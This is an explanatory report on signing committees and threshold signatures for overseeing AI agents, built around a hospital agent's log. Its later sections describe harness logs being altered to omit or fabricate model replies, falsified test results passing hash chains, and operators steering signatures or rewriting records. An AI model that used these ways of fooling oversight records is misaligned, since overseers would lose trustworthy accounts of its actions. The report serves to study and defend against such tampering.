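# Who watches the validators when AI oversight relies on a small signing committee

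## What a signing committee does in AI oversight

A signing committee is a small fixed group whose signatures make a statement valid for everyone who relies on it. Several proposals for AI oversight use outside signatures so that the companies that build and run AI systems are not the only ones vouching for themselves.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an AI agent that handles patient files for a hospital. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. One morning it emails a file to an outside address, and an entry with the time, the file and the recipient is added to the company's log. Under an agreement with the regulator, an entry counts as evidence only if three of five outside bodies have signed it: a university laboratory, an audit firm, an insurer, a patients' association and a standards institute. When a patient complains a year later, the regulator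 opens the entry and counts the signatures.

The agreement addresses a weakness in ordinary logging. According to *Notarized Agents* (2026), every commercial product for observing agents records activity in the agent itself, in its runtime or in the operator's infrastructure. The operator can therefore rewrite the record before anyone else reads it.

Signing starts with a hash function, which condenses a text of any length into a short string called a hash or message digest. If someone changes the recipient's address in the entry, the hash changes too. Each of the five bodies holds a key pair, with a private key that it keeps secret and a matching public key that anyone may have. The audit firm feeds the hash and its private key into a signature algorithm, which outputs a string of bits called a digital signature. The regulator later recomputes the hash from the entry and uses the firm's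 public key to check the signature against it. The check fails if the company has altered the entry since the firm signed it.

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for digital signature algorithms, states that the recipient of a signature can also show it to a third party, such as a court, as evidence of who signed. These uses all depend on the private key staying secret. Anyone who steals the audit firm's key can sign as the firm, and checking the signature will not reveal the theft.

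The five bodies and the regulator also have to agree on what a signature means, which might be "we received this entry at 10:03" or "we saw the file leave". Either is an attestation, a signed statement that something is so. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for recording signed statements, notes a second official sense of the word, which is a signed set of measurements that a computer's hardware stores. This report calls that second sense remote attestation. The regulator, the hospital and any court that hears the patient's case are relying parties, meaning people, firms, states or machines that act on the committee's signature.

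### The two critical numbers

"Three of five" is an example of a k-of-n threshold, which requires at least k of the n members to sign. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for AI chips, includes a short program for counting the signatures. The program skips signatures from anyone not on the list and repeat signatures from the same member, checks each remaining signature against that member's public key, and accepts once it has k valid ones. Without the rule on repeats, the insurer could meet the threshold alone by signing three times. Even with that rule, one organisation might secretly control two of the listed keys. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed protocol for evidence about AI decisions, therefore does not accept different keys as proof of different parties.

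Any k members who act together can get anything signed, true or false, even if the others object. The blocking minority is the smallest group that can prevent all signing. If b members withhold their signatures, the remaining n − b can still reach the threshold as long as b ≤ n − k, so the blocking minority has n − k + 1 members. A member that has lost its key counts toward this number just as a member that objects does.

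| Rule | Members who can sign anything (k) | Members who can block everything (n − k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

Under a 3-of-3 rule, forging a signature requires all three members, but one member's broken server halts all signing. Under 2-of-3, it takes two corrupt members to forge a signature or two absent members to halt signing. The 3-of-5 rule in the hospital case raises both numbers to three.

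The number of members needed to sign (k) and the number needed to block a signature always add up to n + 1. In a committee of five, raising k from three to four therefore makes an improper signature harder to obtain but cuts the blocking minority from three to two. Only a larger committee can raise both numbers, as the step from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 does. However, a larger committee can also give an attacker more groups to target. A 2-of-3 committee has three possible signing pairs, while a 3-of-5 committee has ten possible trios, and the attacker needs to compromise only the weakest group.

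Cryptographers approach the same count by asking how many members can go wrong before a property fails. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, analyse committees whose members hold shares of one key and produce a single signature together. In such a k-of-n scheme, the key stays safe with up to k − 1 compromised members, and signing survives the failure of at most n − k members. In their 3-of-3 example, the key stays safe with two compromised members, but one failure stops signing. Some schemes tolerate fewer failures than these limits, for instance when a faulty member contributes a wrong share and nobody checks the combined result. They also warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, separate the two counts into "participation"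 and "corruption" thresholds, and class four to eight parties as small.

The claim that a forger needs k members holds only if the honest members check what they sign. In the hospital case, two dishonest bodies and one that signs whatever it receives are enough for a forgery.

*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) compared one signature, 2-of-3 and 3-of-3 on signed software packages for robots, running five simulated attacks a thousand times each under every rule. Under all three rules, the detection rate was 97.6% for one attack and 100% for the other four. The single-signer version already covered these attacks, so the result shows that extra signatures did not weaken detection. A quorum is meant to protect against a corrupt signer, and the case for that protection still rests on the counting argument that an attacker must compromise at least k signers when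 k signatures are required. Using three signatures instead of one enlarged the signed envelope from 457 to 1,200 bytes and made bulk checking 2.46 times slower. This overhead is small compared with the work of getting several organisations to guard keys and answer requests.

### Collusion, capture and loss of liveness

Collusion is secret cooperation among enough members to sign or block something improperly. Suppose the hospital's agent sent the file to a stranger. The audit firm, the insurer and the standards institute privately agree to sign an entry that names the patient's own doctor as the recipient. The laboratory and the patients' association refuse to sign, but the entry needs only three signatures.

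Capture occurs when those a committee is meant to check influence its members through appointment, pay, access or pressure. The members need not communicate with each other. Suppose the company pays all five bodies and renews their contracts every year. The laboratory questions a series of entries, the company replaces it with a more compliant laboratory, and the other four bodies infer that questioning entries could lose them their contracts. Every later signature is genuine, and there is no conspiracy to uncover. A threshold of three protects against members who fail independently, but here the company influences all of them.

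Liveness is the committee's ability to keep signing valid statements when they are needed. It can fail without anyone being dishonest. If, over the new year, the insurer's server is down, the laboratory has mislaid its key, and the only person who can sign for the patients' association is on leave, their three missing signatures are enough to block a true entry from becoming evidence. How often this happens depends on how reliable the members are and whether their failures share a cause. Lowering k makes this less likely but makes collusion easier.

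Leaving an entry unsigned can hurt the company or help it, depending on what the committee is there to sign. If the entry records a leak of patient data, the company may benefit, because an unsigned entry cannot count against it.

### Four things a committee might sign

In AI oversight the candidates are log records, approvals of an agent's action, audit findings, and changes to the rules built into AI chips.

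Operators already keep logs, but as of December 2026, signing by outsiders is still a proposal, with several variants. In *Notarized Agents*, every service that an agent contacts signs a receipt for what it saw and publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log. *HANSARD* (2026), a reference architecture for investigating AI systems after an incident, places witnesses with their own signing keys at five points that an agent's activity has to pass, including calls to the model and to outside tools. Both designs take control of the record away from the agent, but neither has five bodies vote on one entry, since a receipt in *Notarized Agents* depends only on the service that issued it. The law also leaves this open. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but doesn't specify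 which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. Those duties don't begin until December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Having several signers approve an agent's action is also a proposal, though one with working code. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent that wants to deploy new software asks a hub for permission and receives a random identifier for that request. The agent then collects signed attestations from three separate sources, covering the software's tests, code review and security scan. Each attestation includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse an old one. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed policy and refuses by default.

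This works like a 3-of-3 committee for blocking an action, because a single missing attestation stops it. It is weaker than such a committee against a false approval, because each source attests to a different fact. Someone who steals the security scanner's key can pass off dangerous software as clean, and accurate attestations about tests and reviews will not expose the false one. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts this as a limit of the model, in which the hub verifies that a source signed but has to assume that what it signed is true.

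Audit findings are the furthest along, because outsiders already assess AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits into four levels by how much confidence a finding deserves. In January 2026 they placed the best current audits at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. They also suggest that auditors form consortia when one firm lacks the expertise. Requiring k of n auditors to sign a finding before it takes effect would go further, and remains a proposal.

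AI chips could be designed to follow a rule only if enough parties have signed it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can verify or restrict what the chip does. The power to change the chip's rules could lie with anyone from its owner to a quorum of states. Consumer devices already require a single signer, accepting only updates that carry the manufacturer's signature. The k-of-n version is still a design with a research plan, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates would cost $10 million to $100 million. The relying party is the chip, which applies any rule with enough signatures and cannot detect whether a government signed under pressure.

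### Who chooses the members

The arithmetic above takes the list of members as given. Brandão and colleagues ask who decides and enforces who the participants are. In their easiest scenario, a single dealer sets up the group and hands out the key shares, which reintroduces one trusted party at the start. Brandão and Peralta's baseline assumes that all parties know from the outset who the others are, and they treat any earlier agreement on membership as a separate problem.

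A signing committee replaces trust in one party with trust in several. This can be worthwhile because corrupting three organisations is generally harder than corrupting one. Appointments are also easier to oversee than log entries, since they are infrequent and can be made in public, whereas log entries may arrive by the thousand. But someone must still choose, check and replace the committee's members, and whoever does so needs oversight too.

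The proposals differ on who should watch the validators. *AIREP* leaves it to the verifier, whose own policy must accept a witness as independent, so in the hospital case the regulator would have to investigate all five bodies itself. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an update may change which parties can approve later updates. Unless membership changes need a higher threshold, the k members who can approve any other update can also remove the rest. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its legitimacy would come from the government's final approval of its standards, but the government may also be a customer of the companies under audit.

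## How a threshold signature is made and whom it identifies

The five bodies in the hospital case could approve a log entry in two ways. Each could attach its own signature and leave the regulator to count them. Or they could use a threshold signature, in which each body holds a share of one private key and any three, but no fewer, can jointly produce a single signature.

### Splitting a key into shares

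A textbook puzzle asks how many padlocks a cabinet needs so that any six of eleven scientists can open it but no five can. The answer is 462, with 252 keys for each scientist. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, uses a curve instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The secret is the curve's height at x = 0, and each member receives the curve's height at a different nonzero x.

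Suppose the laboratory, the audit firm and the insurer share the secret key 7 under a 2-of-3 rule. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts (13 becomes 2). Whoever splits the key picks a random slope, here 3, and gets the line f(x) = 7 + 3x.

| Member | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Audit firm | 2 | 13 | 2 |
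| Insurer | 3 | 16 | 5 |

The laboratory and the audit firm can recover the key together. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. Equivalently, 2·10 − 1·2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The multipliers 2 and −1 depend only on which members take part. For the audit firm and the insurer, the multipliers are 3 and −2, and 3·2 − 2·5 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11.

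One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The laboratory knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10 and the audit firm's share would be 9. If the secret were 1, the slope would be 9 and the audit firm's share would be 8. Each secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one line through the laboratory's point. Because the slope is random, all eleven secrets are equally likely, and more computing power would not help the laboratory narrow them down.

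One of Shamir's examples was a company's cheque-signing machine. Three executives insert magnetic cards, and the machine rebuilds the key from their shares, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine briefly holds the whole key, so anyone who has tampered with it could keep a copy. Five organisations that don't trust each other would also have to agree on who hosts the machine.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

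*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591), by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies a way to sign without anyone rebuilding the key. The RFC is informational and is not an internet standard.

FROST relies on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. A toy version raises 2 to the power of a secret number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. The secret key 7 gives 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13, the group's public key. The members' shares 10, 2 and 5 give their public values 12, 4 and 9. Anyone could find secrets this small by trial and error, but the specification's groups have at least 2²⁵² possible secrets.

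Suppose the laboratory and the audit firm now sign a log entry. A coordinator passes messages between them.

In the first round, each member draws two random secret numbers, called nonces, and sends their public values to the coordinator as commitments. Say the laboratory draws 4 and 1, and the audit firm draws 3 and 5.

In the second round, the coordinator sends both members the log entry and the full set of commitments. From these, each member uses hash functions to compute a binding factor for every signer and one common challenge. Say the binding factors are 2 for the laboratory and 3 for the audit firm, and the challenge is 5. Each member combines its nonces, which gives the laboratory 4 + 1·2 = 6 and the audit firm 3 + 5·3 = 18, or 7. It then adds the product of its multiplier, its key share and the challenge. The results are the signature shares:

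- Laboratory: 6 + 2·10·5 = 106, which is 7 modulo 11.
- Audit firm: 7 − 1·2·5 = −3, which is 8 modulo 11.

Finally, the coordinator adds the shares and gets 7 + 8 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. A single signer with the whole key 7 and the combined nonce 6 + 7 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, would have computed 2 + 7·5 = 37, which is also 4 modulo 11. The signature is this 4 together with the combined commitment, 2² = 4. The regulator needs only the entry and the public key 13 to check it. It recomputes the challenge and confirms that 2⁴ and 4·13⁵ both equal 16 modulo 23.

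The nonces keep the coordinator from working out a member's key share from its signature share. Members must delete each nonce after one use, because reuse can expose the key share. The binding factors tie each signature share to one message and one set of commitments, which blocks forgery attacks that worked on earlier schemes of this type.

Crites, Gouvea and colleagues (2026) point out in *FROST* that the output is a standard EdDSA signature, which existing software can check. The regulator would not need special software for a committee's signature. It also could not tell from the signature whether a committee made it, since one company holding the whole key would produce signatures that look the same.

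### What the coordinator can do, and what happens to a bad share

The coordinator chooses which members take part, relays their messages, adds up the shares and publishes the result. It never receives a secret. According to Connolly and colleagues, a corrupt coordinator working with k − 1 corrupt members cannot forge a signature, although it can halt signing by dropping messages. Members can also sign without a coordinator by sending their messages directly to each other.

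Whoever chooses the signers can weaken AI oversight even when the cryptography works correctly. If the company that runs the hospital's agent also runs the coordinator, it can send every entry to the three most lenient bodies. The other two might never see an entry they would have questioned. This breaks no rule of FROST, which assumes that someone outside the protocol has chosen both the coordinator and the signers.

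The coordinator also supplies the text to be signed. Connolly and colleagues recommend that members check this text, so that they don't sign arbitrary messages on request, but let each application decide what to check.

If the audit firm sends 9 instead of 8, the sum becomes 5 and the signature fails. The coordinator can then test each share against the member's public value and commitments. In the toy example, 2 raised to the audit firm's share must equal 3 modulo 23. The correct share, 8, gives 3, but 9 gives 6, so the coordinator knows the audit firm's share was bad.

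That signing attempt still fails. Once the coordinator has picked three of the five bodies, all three must finish correctly, even if the other two are ready to step in. Otherwise the coordinator has to start again with a different set. FROST cannot identify a member that sends nothing, and it leaves removing troublesome members to the application.

### Who has known the whole key

Members must already hold their key shares before they can sign with FROST, and the specification does not prescribe how they get them. One option is for a trusted dealer to create the key, split it and hand out the shares. The dealer has to use good randomness, keep the key confidential and delete it afterwards.

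Members can check part of this work. In the toy example, the dealer publishes 13 and 8, the public values of the secret 7 and the slope 3. The audit firm, at x = 2, computes 13·8² modulo 23 and gets 4, which matches the public value of its own share. If all members see the same published numbers and every check succeeds, their shares lie on one line. But no calculation can show that the dealer deleted the 7. A dealer that kept it can sign in the committee's name for as long as anyone accepts the public key. If the company under oversight dealt the shares, the hospital's regulator would again have to trust the company's word.

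Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Every member acts as a dealer for a random line of its own, sends each member a share of it, and adds up the shares it receives. The following lines produce the same key and shares as before:

| Line chosen by | Line | Sent to laboratory | Sent to audit firm | Sent to insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 2 + 5x | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Audit firm | 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
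| Insurer | 1 + 8x | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum (modulo 11) | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The key is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, but no member has seen all three numbers. Two members could still pool their final shares and compute the key, as a 2-of-3 rule allows.

This method needs more from the network between the members, because it requires a secure broadcast channel. The documentation of *frost-core 3.0.0*, a software library for FROST, requires all participants to see the same public commitments, which they would not if a member sent different values to different colleagues. The public key looks the same whether a dealer or the members together generated it, so a regulator can find out only by observing the procedure or relying on someone who did.

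### One signature or a list

Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, call a plain list of k signatures the "trivial" scheme and say it is the most widely used scheme that identifies its signers. Bitcoin transactions that need several signatures work this way. Each member creates its own key pair, so the committee needs neither a dealer nor joint key generation.

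The list takes more space to store and more work to check. With the most common EdDSA parameters, one signature takes 64 bytes, so three take 192, and the regulator performs three checks instead of one. For a committee of five, 128 extra bytes per entry hardly matter. The saving matters more with hundreds of signers, or where a device can check only one ordinary signature.

A list also gives better information when a signature check fails. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a k-of-n check for decisions about AI agents and tests it with three simulated signers and 1,000 events per scenario. The verifier rejected every event that had too few signatures and did not count the same key twice. It also reports "insufficient signatures" separately from "invalid signature", so an operator can distinguish an absent signer from a possible attack. A regulator can't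 tell from a failed threshold signature which of these happened. The test shows that the code counts correctly, but because the signers were simulated, it doesn't show whether three real organisations would act independently.

Outsiders learn the most from a list, because they can see which three bodies signed the hospital's entry and, by elimination, which two did not. A FROST signature reveals neither the signers nor the threshold.

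### Private, accountable and traceable signatures

Boneh and Komlo (2022), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call a scheme private if the signature reveals nothing about who signed, as with FROST, and accountable if anyone can identify all the signers from the signature, as with a plain list of individual signatures.

Privacy can protect members from the company they check. If three of the five bodies sign an entry that records a leak of patient data, the company cannot tell from the signature whose contracts to cancel. This protection disappears if the company runs the coordinator, which receives each signer's share. Privacy also protects dishonest members. If the entry is false, each of the five bodies can deny having signed it, and the patient cannot use the signature to prove which ones did.

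An accountable threshold signature instead identifies who signed. In Boneh and Komlo's example, if three of five bank executives approve a fraudulent transfer, the signature identifies those three. This suits audit findings, since auditors can expect to answer for them by name. For log entries it has a drawback, because the company learns whom to pressure, and anyone who has bribed a member can check that the member did what they were paid to do. Named signatures could also serve as evidence in schemes that pay members to report collusion.

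An accountable scheme must also prevent one group of signers from framing another. Boneh, Partap and Rotem explain that signers in a private scheme cannot just add their names to the message, because they could add other people's names instead. Identifying three of five members takes only 4 bits, since there are ten possible trios, but the signature must also prove that those three members' keys were used, and even that proof does not show who used them.

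Boneh and Komlo propose a hybrid that hides the signers from the public but lets the holder of a tracing key identify them. In its general form, k members first make an accountable signature. A combiner, which assembles the shares as FROST's coordinator does, encrypts that signature and attaches a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets anyone verify that the encrypted text contains a valid accountable signature without seeing the signature itself. The regulator checks the proof, and the holder of the tracing key can decrypt the signature to see who signed.

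In Boneh and Komlo's scheme, every valid signature contains the information needed to trace who signed it. A simpler design would have the combiner keep a record of who signed what, but they reject this because corrupt members could collude with the combiner to leave a signature out of the record or delete the entry later.

Someone has to be trusted with the tracing key. If the company held the key, it could find out who signed a damaging entry. If the committee held it, the signers of a false entry could obstruct the investigation into themselves. A regulator is a more natural holder, but members would have to trust it not to trace signatures routinely, because a signature does not show whether anyone has traced it. Boneh and Komlo suggest either a trusted party or several parties that each hold a share of the key. Splitting the key creates a second small committee, and someone has to choose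 its members too.

Under Boneh and Komlo's security definition, an attacker who has both the tracing key and the combiner's key must still be unable to forge a signature or frame an honest member. A leaked tracing key therefore compromises the members' privacy but doesn't invalidate the log. If the holder of the tracing key destroys or loses it, the scheme becomes an ordinary private one.

The three options compare as follows for a 3-of-5 committee, at 32 bytes per number. The hybrid figures are for the simpler of Boneh and Komlo's two efficient versions.

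| | List of three signatures | FROST | Boneh and Komlo's hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature size | 192 bytes | 64 bytes | 768 bytes |
| Public key size | 160 bytes | 32 bytes | 448 bytes |
| Work to verify | Three checks | One check | Grows with n |
| Who can identify the signers from the signature | Everyone | Nobody | Holder of the tracing key |

### Fewer than k corrupt members

The security of a threshold signature depends on fewer than k members being corrupt. An attacker who controls f members, where f is less than k, still needs signature shares on the same message from at least k − f honest members to produce a signature. The security proofs for FROST also assume that key generation was secure and that certain mathematical problems are hard.

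The proofs assume that fewer than k members are corrupt. A member counts as corrupt if a hacker has copied its share, if it has taken a bribe, or if it signs whatever its largest client wants. Whether five particular organisations meet this assumption depends on who owns, pays and threatens them, which the proofs do not cover.

The condition also has to hold over time. An attacker who steals one share a week from a 3-of-5 committee can forge its signature on any message after three weeks. Shamir's remedy is to issue new shares from a new curve with the same secret, so that old and new shares do not combine. The attacker then needs three shares from the same period between refreshes. But Boneh and colleagues note that an attacker who gets enough shares from one period can keep forging after later refreshes, because the public key never changes. Three former members who kept their shares from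 the same period could do this too. With a plain list of public keys, a member who replaces its private key also needs a new public key, but relying parties can remove a compromised key from the list.

Older proofs for FROST covered an attacker who chooses its victims before the attack starts. Crites, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Security of FROST*, analysed an attacker who chooses them during the attack. Using the same assumptions as before, they proved security against up to half of the k − 1 corruptions that FROST is meant to withstand, but going further required a new mathematical assumption. Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL*, presented a variant that does not need it. The difference between the two kinds of attacker matters less for small committees, because there are fewer sets of members to corrupt.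 A committee of five has only ten possible pairs, so a proof can guess in advance which pair will be corrupted and lose only a factor of ten in the security bound.

FROST does not resist quantum attacks, a drawback for log entries that may serve as evidence many years later. NIST is collecting threshold schemes for public analysis and had received 60 preview write-ups by October 2026. They include FROST and several threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to withstand quantum attacks. Full submissions are still to come, and Brandão and Peralta ask that each one describe what breaks when more members are corrupt than the scheme allows.

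Whom a committee's signature identifies depends on the signature scheme. If k corrupt members produce a false signature, a private scheme gives no clue to who made it, while in an accountable or traceable scheme the signature can be traced to corrupt members' keys. This is because even k or more corrupt members working together cannot produce a signature that traces to an honest member.

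## What signatures on AI logs and agent actions prove

When a regulator opens a hospital's AI log after a patient's complaint, the committee's signature lets the regulator check whether anyone has changed an entry since the committee signed it. The signature doesn't prove that the entry matches what the agent did, or that the log includes every email the agent sent.

Suppose the agent sent the file to a stranger and the company wants to hide this. The table compares the committee's signatures with the records of a mail server that the company doesn't control.

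| What the company does | The committee's signatures | The mail server's record |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the recipient after the committee signs | No longer match the entry | Shows a different recipient |
| Writes the wrong recipient before the committee signs | Match the entry | Shows a different recipient |
| Writes no entry | Do not exist | Shows an email with no entry |

If the five bodies attest only to having received an entry, they can all sign in good faith even when the company wrote the wrong recipient from the start. According to *AIREP*, anyone with a valid key can issue a correctly signed false report. Even the protocol's highest assurance class, which requires an independent witness, covers only who wrote a record and whether the chain of records still reaches the point the witness signed.

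### Why a signed log can still be incomplete

A common way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. The company could still rewrite the whole chain. An outside party can prevent this by holding a checkpoint, a signed copy of the latest hash.

Zhao proves that these protections cannot establish that a log is complete if they cover only the entries that the audited party supplies. Zhao compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval, and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email that nobody approved, but logs only the first two. The log, signatures, hash chain and checkpoint are identical in both histories, so any rule based only on this material must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the third email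 was sent, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it wasn't, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

Adding signers does not help, because all five bodies in the hospital case would receive the same two entries. The proof also shows that completeness cannot be guaranteed even if the company only leaves actions out and never records one that did not happen.

Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than proving it. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its AI agent sent, and another party keeps a complete list of approvals. A single email in the agent's own log with no matching approval contradicts the claim, however many other records are missing.

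In Zhao's worked example, the signature on a firm's log verifies and the log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. Zhao doesn't conclude that the firm hid the fourth, because the agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it. Zhao invented these records for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent.

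The gateway in this example belongs to the same firm as the agent, but a different team runs it. That separation may be enough for an internal audit. The hospital's regulator is checking the whole firm, so it would need a record from outside the firm, such as one from the hospital's mail server.

Entries can also go missing without any dishonesty. If a system approves a request before writing the log entry, a crash in between leaves no record of the approval. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured how much waiting for each entry to reach storage slowed a prototype on a single computer. Without waiting, the prototype signed and logged about 27,200 requests a second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited, it handled about 240 a second, with a median delay of 16 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for an agent that sends a few emails a minute.

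Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt showing whether a log entry had reached storage. A client who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching entry. But the signer can still drop entries before sealing them into a batch. The signer can also show different histories to different people if no outside witness compares those histories.

### The 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) on the records that an agent's harness keeps. A harness is the software that passes messages between the language model and its tools and logs what happened. The researchers added a hash chain to the record of one harness, the coding tool aider, and then made it write a false record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

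A separate process kept a ledger that the harness could not write to. The ledger listed every request to the model, every reply, every process that started, and every file that changed. Comparing it with the record revealed all 14 omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and all 14 fabrications, which appeared only in the record.

The hash chain was bound to miss all 28 because the harness computed it over whatever the harness had written. The ledger also had an easy task, since the experimenters knew in advance what was false. A harder test gives a better idea of how the ledger would work in an audit. For 84 new runs with a different company's model, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before any records existed and checked one record at a time. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115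 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until they added exemptions, some of which they wrote after reading those records.

The ledger also exposed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This problem or one other left tool calls out of SWE-agent's records on 19 of 28 runs, though each record looked complete.

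Committee members who read entries carefully before signing may still miss such problems, because they have only the company's account and nothing to compare it with. Dai and colleagues also tested whether readers could spot subtle changes to 115 records. Three people read each copy, and by majority vote they flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals.

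An outside ledger can also record false information if the harness shows the model the same false information that it writes in the record. Dai and colleagues created this case by changing failed test results to passes before the model saw them. The ledger's copy of the messages contained the false results, but its list of processes included the failed tests' exit codes, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

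The ledger's reliability also depends on who runs it. If the company in the hospital case kept it, the regulator would be comparing two of the company's own records. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched exactly. An outsider who can obtain such copies can check the operator's ledger instead of trusting it. The experiments covered five coding harnesses on tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the comparison works for longer tasks or other kinds of agent.

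As of September 2026, outside records were not standard practice. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Zhao recommends that standards specify who or what writes a second record for every class of consequential action, and that operators routinely compare the two records.

### What Article 12 requires

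The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, but it does not require a second writer for the log. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention signatures, outside witnesses or tests of completeness, so a company could comply with a log that it alone writes and stores.

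The starting dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were running late. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

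Article 12 would cover the hospital's agent only if the agent's intended use counted as high-risk. An assistant that only files and emails documents might not qualify as high-risk, and any duty to keep a log would then have to come from the agreement with the regulator or from other laws.

### Approving an action before it happens

Even a true and complete log cannot bring back an email or undo a faulty software release. Salfeld-Nebgen therefore moves the signatures to the moment before an action. In the software deployment example outlined earlier, the agent acts as a courier for evidence, in five steps:

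1. The agent declares to a central hub that it intends to deploy to production. The hub issues a random identifier for the request and lists the attestations it needs.
2. The agent contacts the testing, code review and security scanning services. Each service checks one condition and signs its finding together with its own name, the identifier and an expiry time. The testing service might attest that the tests passed and covered 94.2% of the code.
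3. The hub checks each signature against a public key that it registered in advance. It also checks that the identifiers match, that no attestation has expired and that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the findings. The tests must have passed with at least 80% coverage, and the code needs at least two approvals and no unresolved comments. The scan must show no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.
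5. If the policy allows the deployment, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a permission limited to that action. It logs the decision together with the original attestations.

An outsider can later repeat the check from the log, because the same findings always lead to the same decision. The agent cannot forge the evidence because it does not have the services' private keys. But the hub must accept each finding as true, so a false attestation or a stolen key can still defeat the check.

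Facts can also change after the check. Suppose the security service scans the software at 12:00 and its attestation expires at 12:05. A researcher discloses a serious flaw in the software at 12:02, and the agent deploys the software at 12:04. Every signature is valid, and the finding was accurate at 12:00. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests short expiry times or a fresh check just before the action, which reduce the time in which facts can change but don't eliminate it.

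The system also has limits that signatures do not address. The hub controls only the actions that the organisation decides need approval. The policy may be wrong, and an agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that the policy allows individually. Salfeld-Nebgen published working proof-of-concept code but no measurements of its performance or the delay it adds.

An approval also has to specify what it covers. In another part of Zhao's worked example, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy requires an approval from a separate server, naming the recipient and the hash of the attachment. That server has no such approval, so the email violates the policy. The chat confirmation does not meet the requirement because the agent's own interface wrote it and nothing ties it to that recipient and file. Even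 an approval that met the policy would not show what the user understood.

Salfeld-Nebgen's printed example has a similar gap. The testing service signs the identifier and its results, but not a hash of the software it tested, so the service and the hub need another way to ensure they are referring to the same version.

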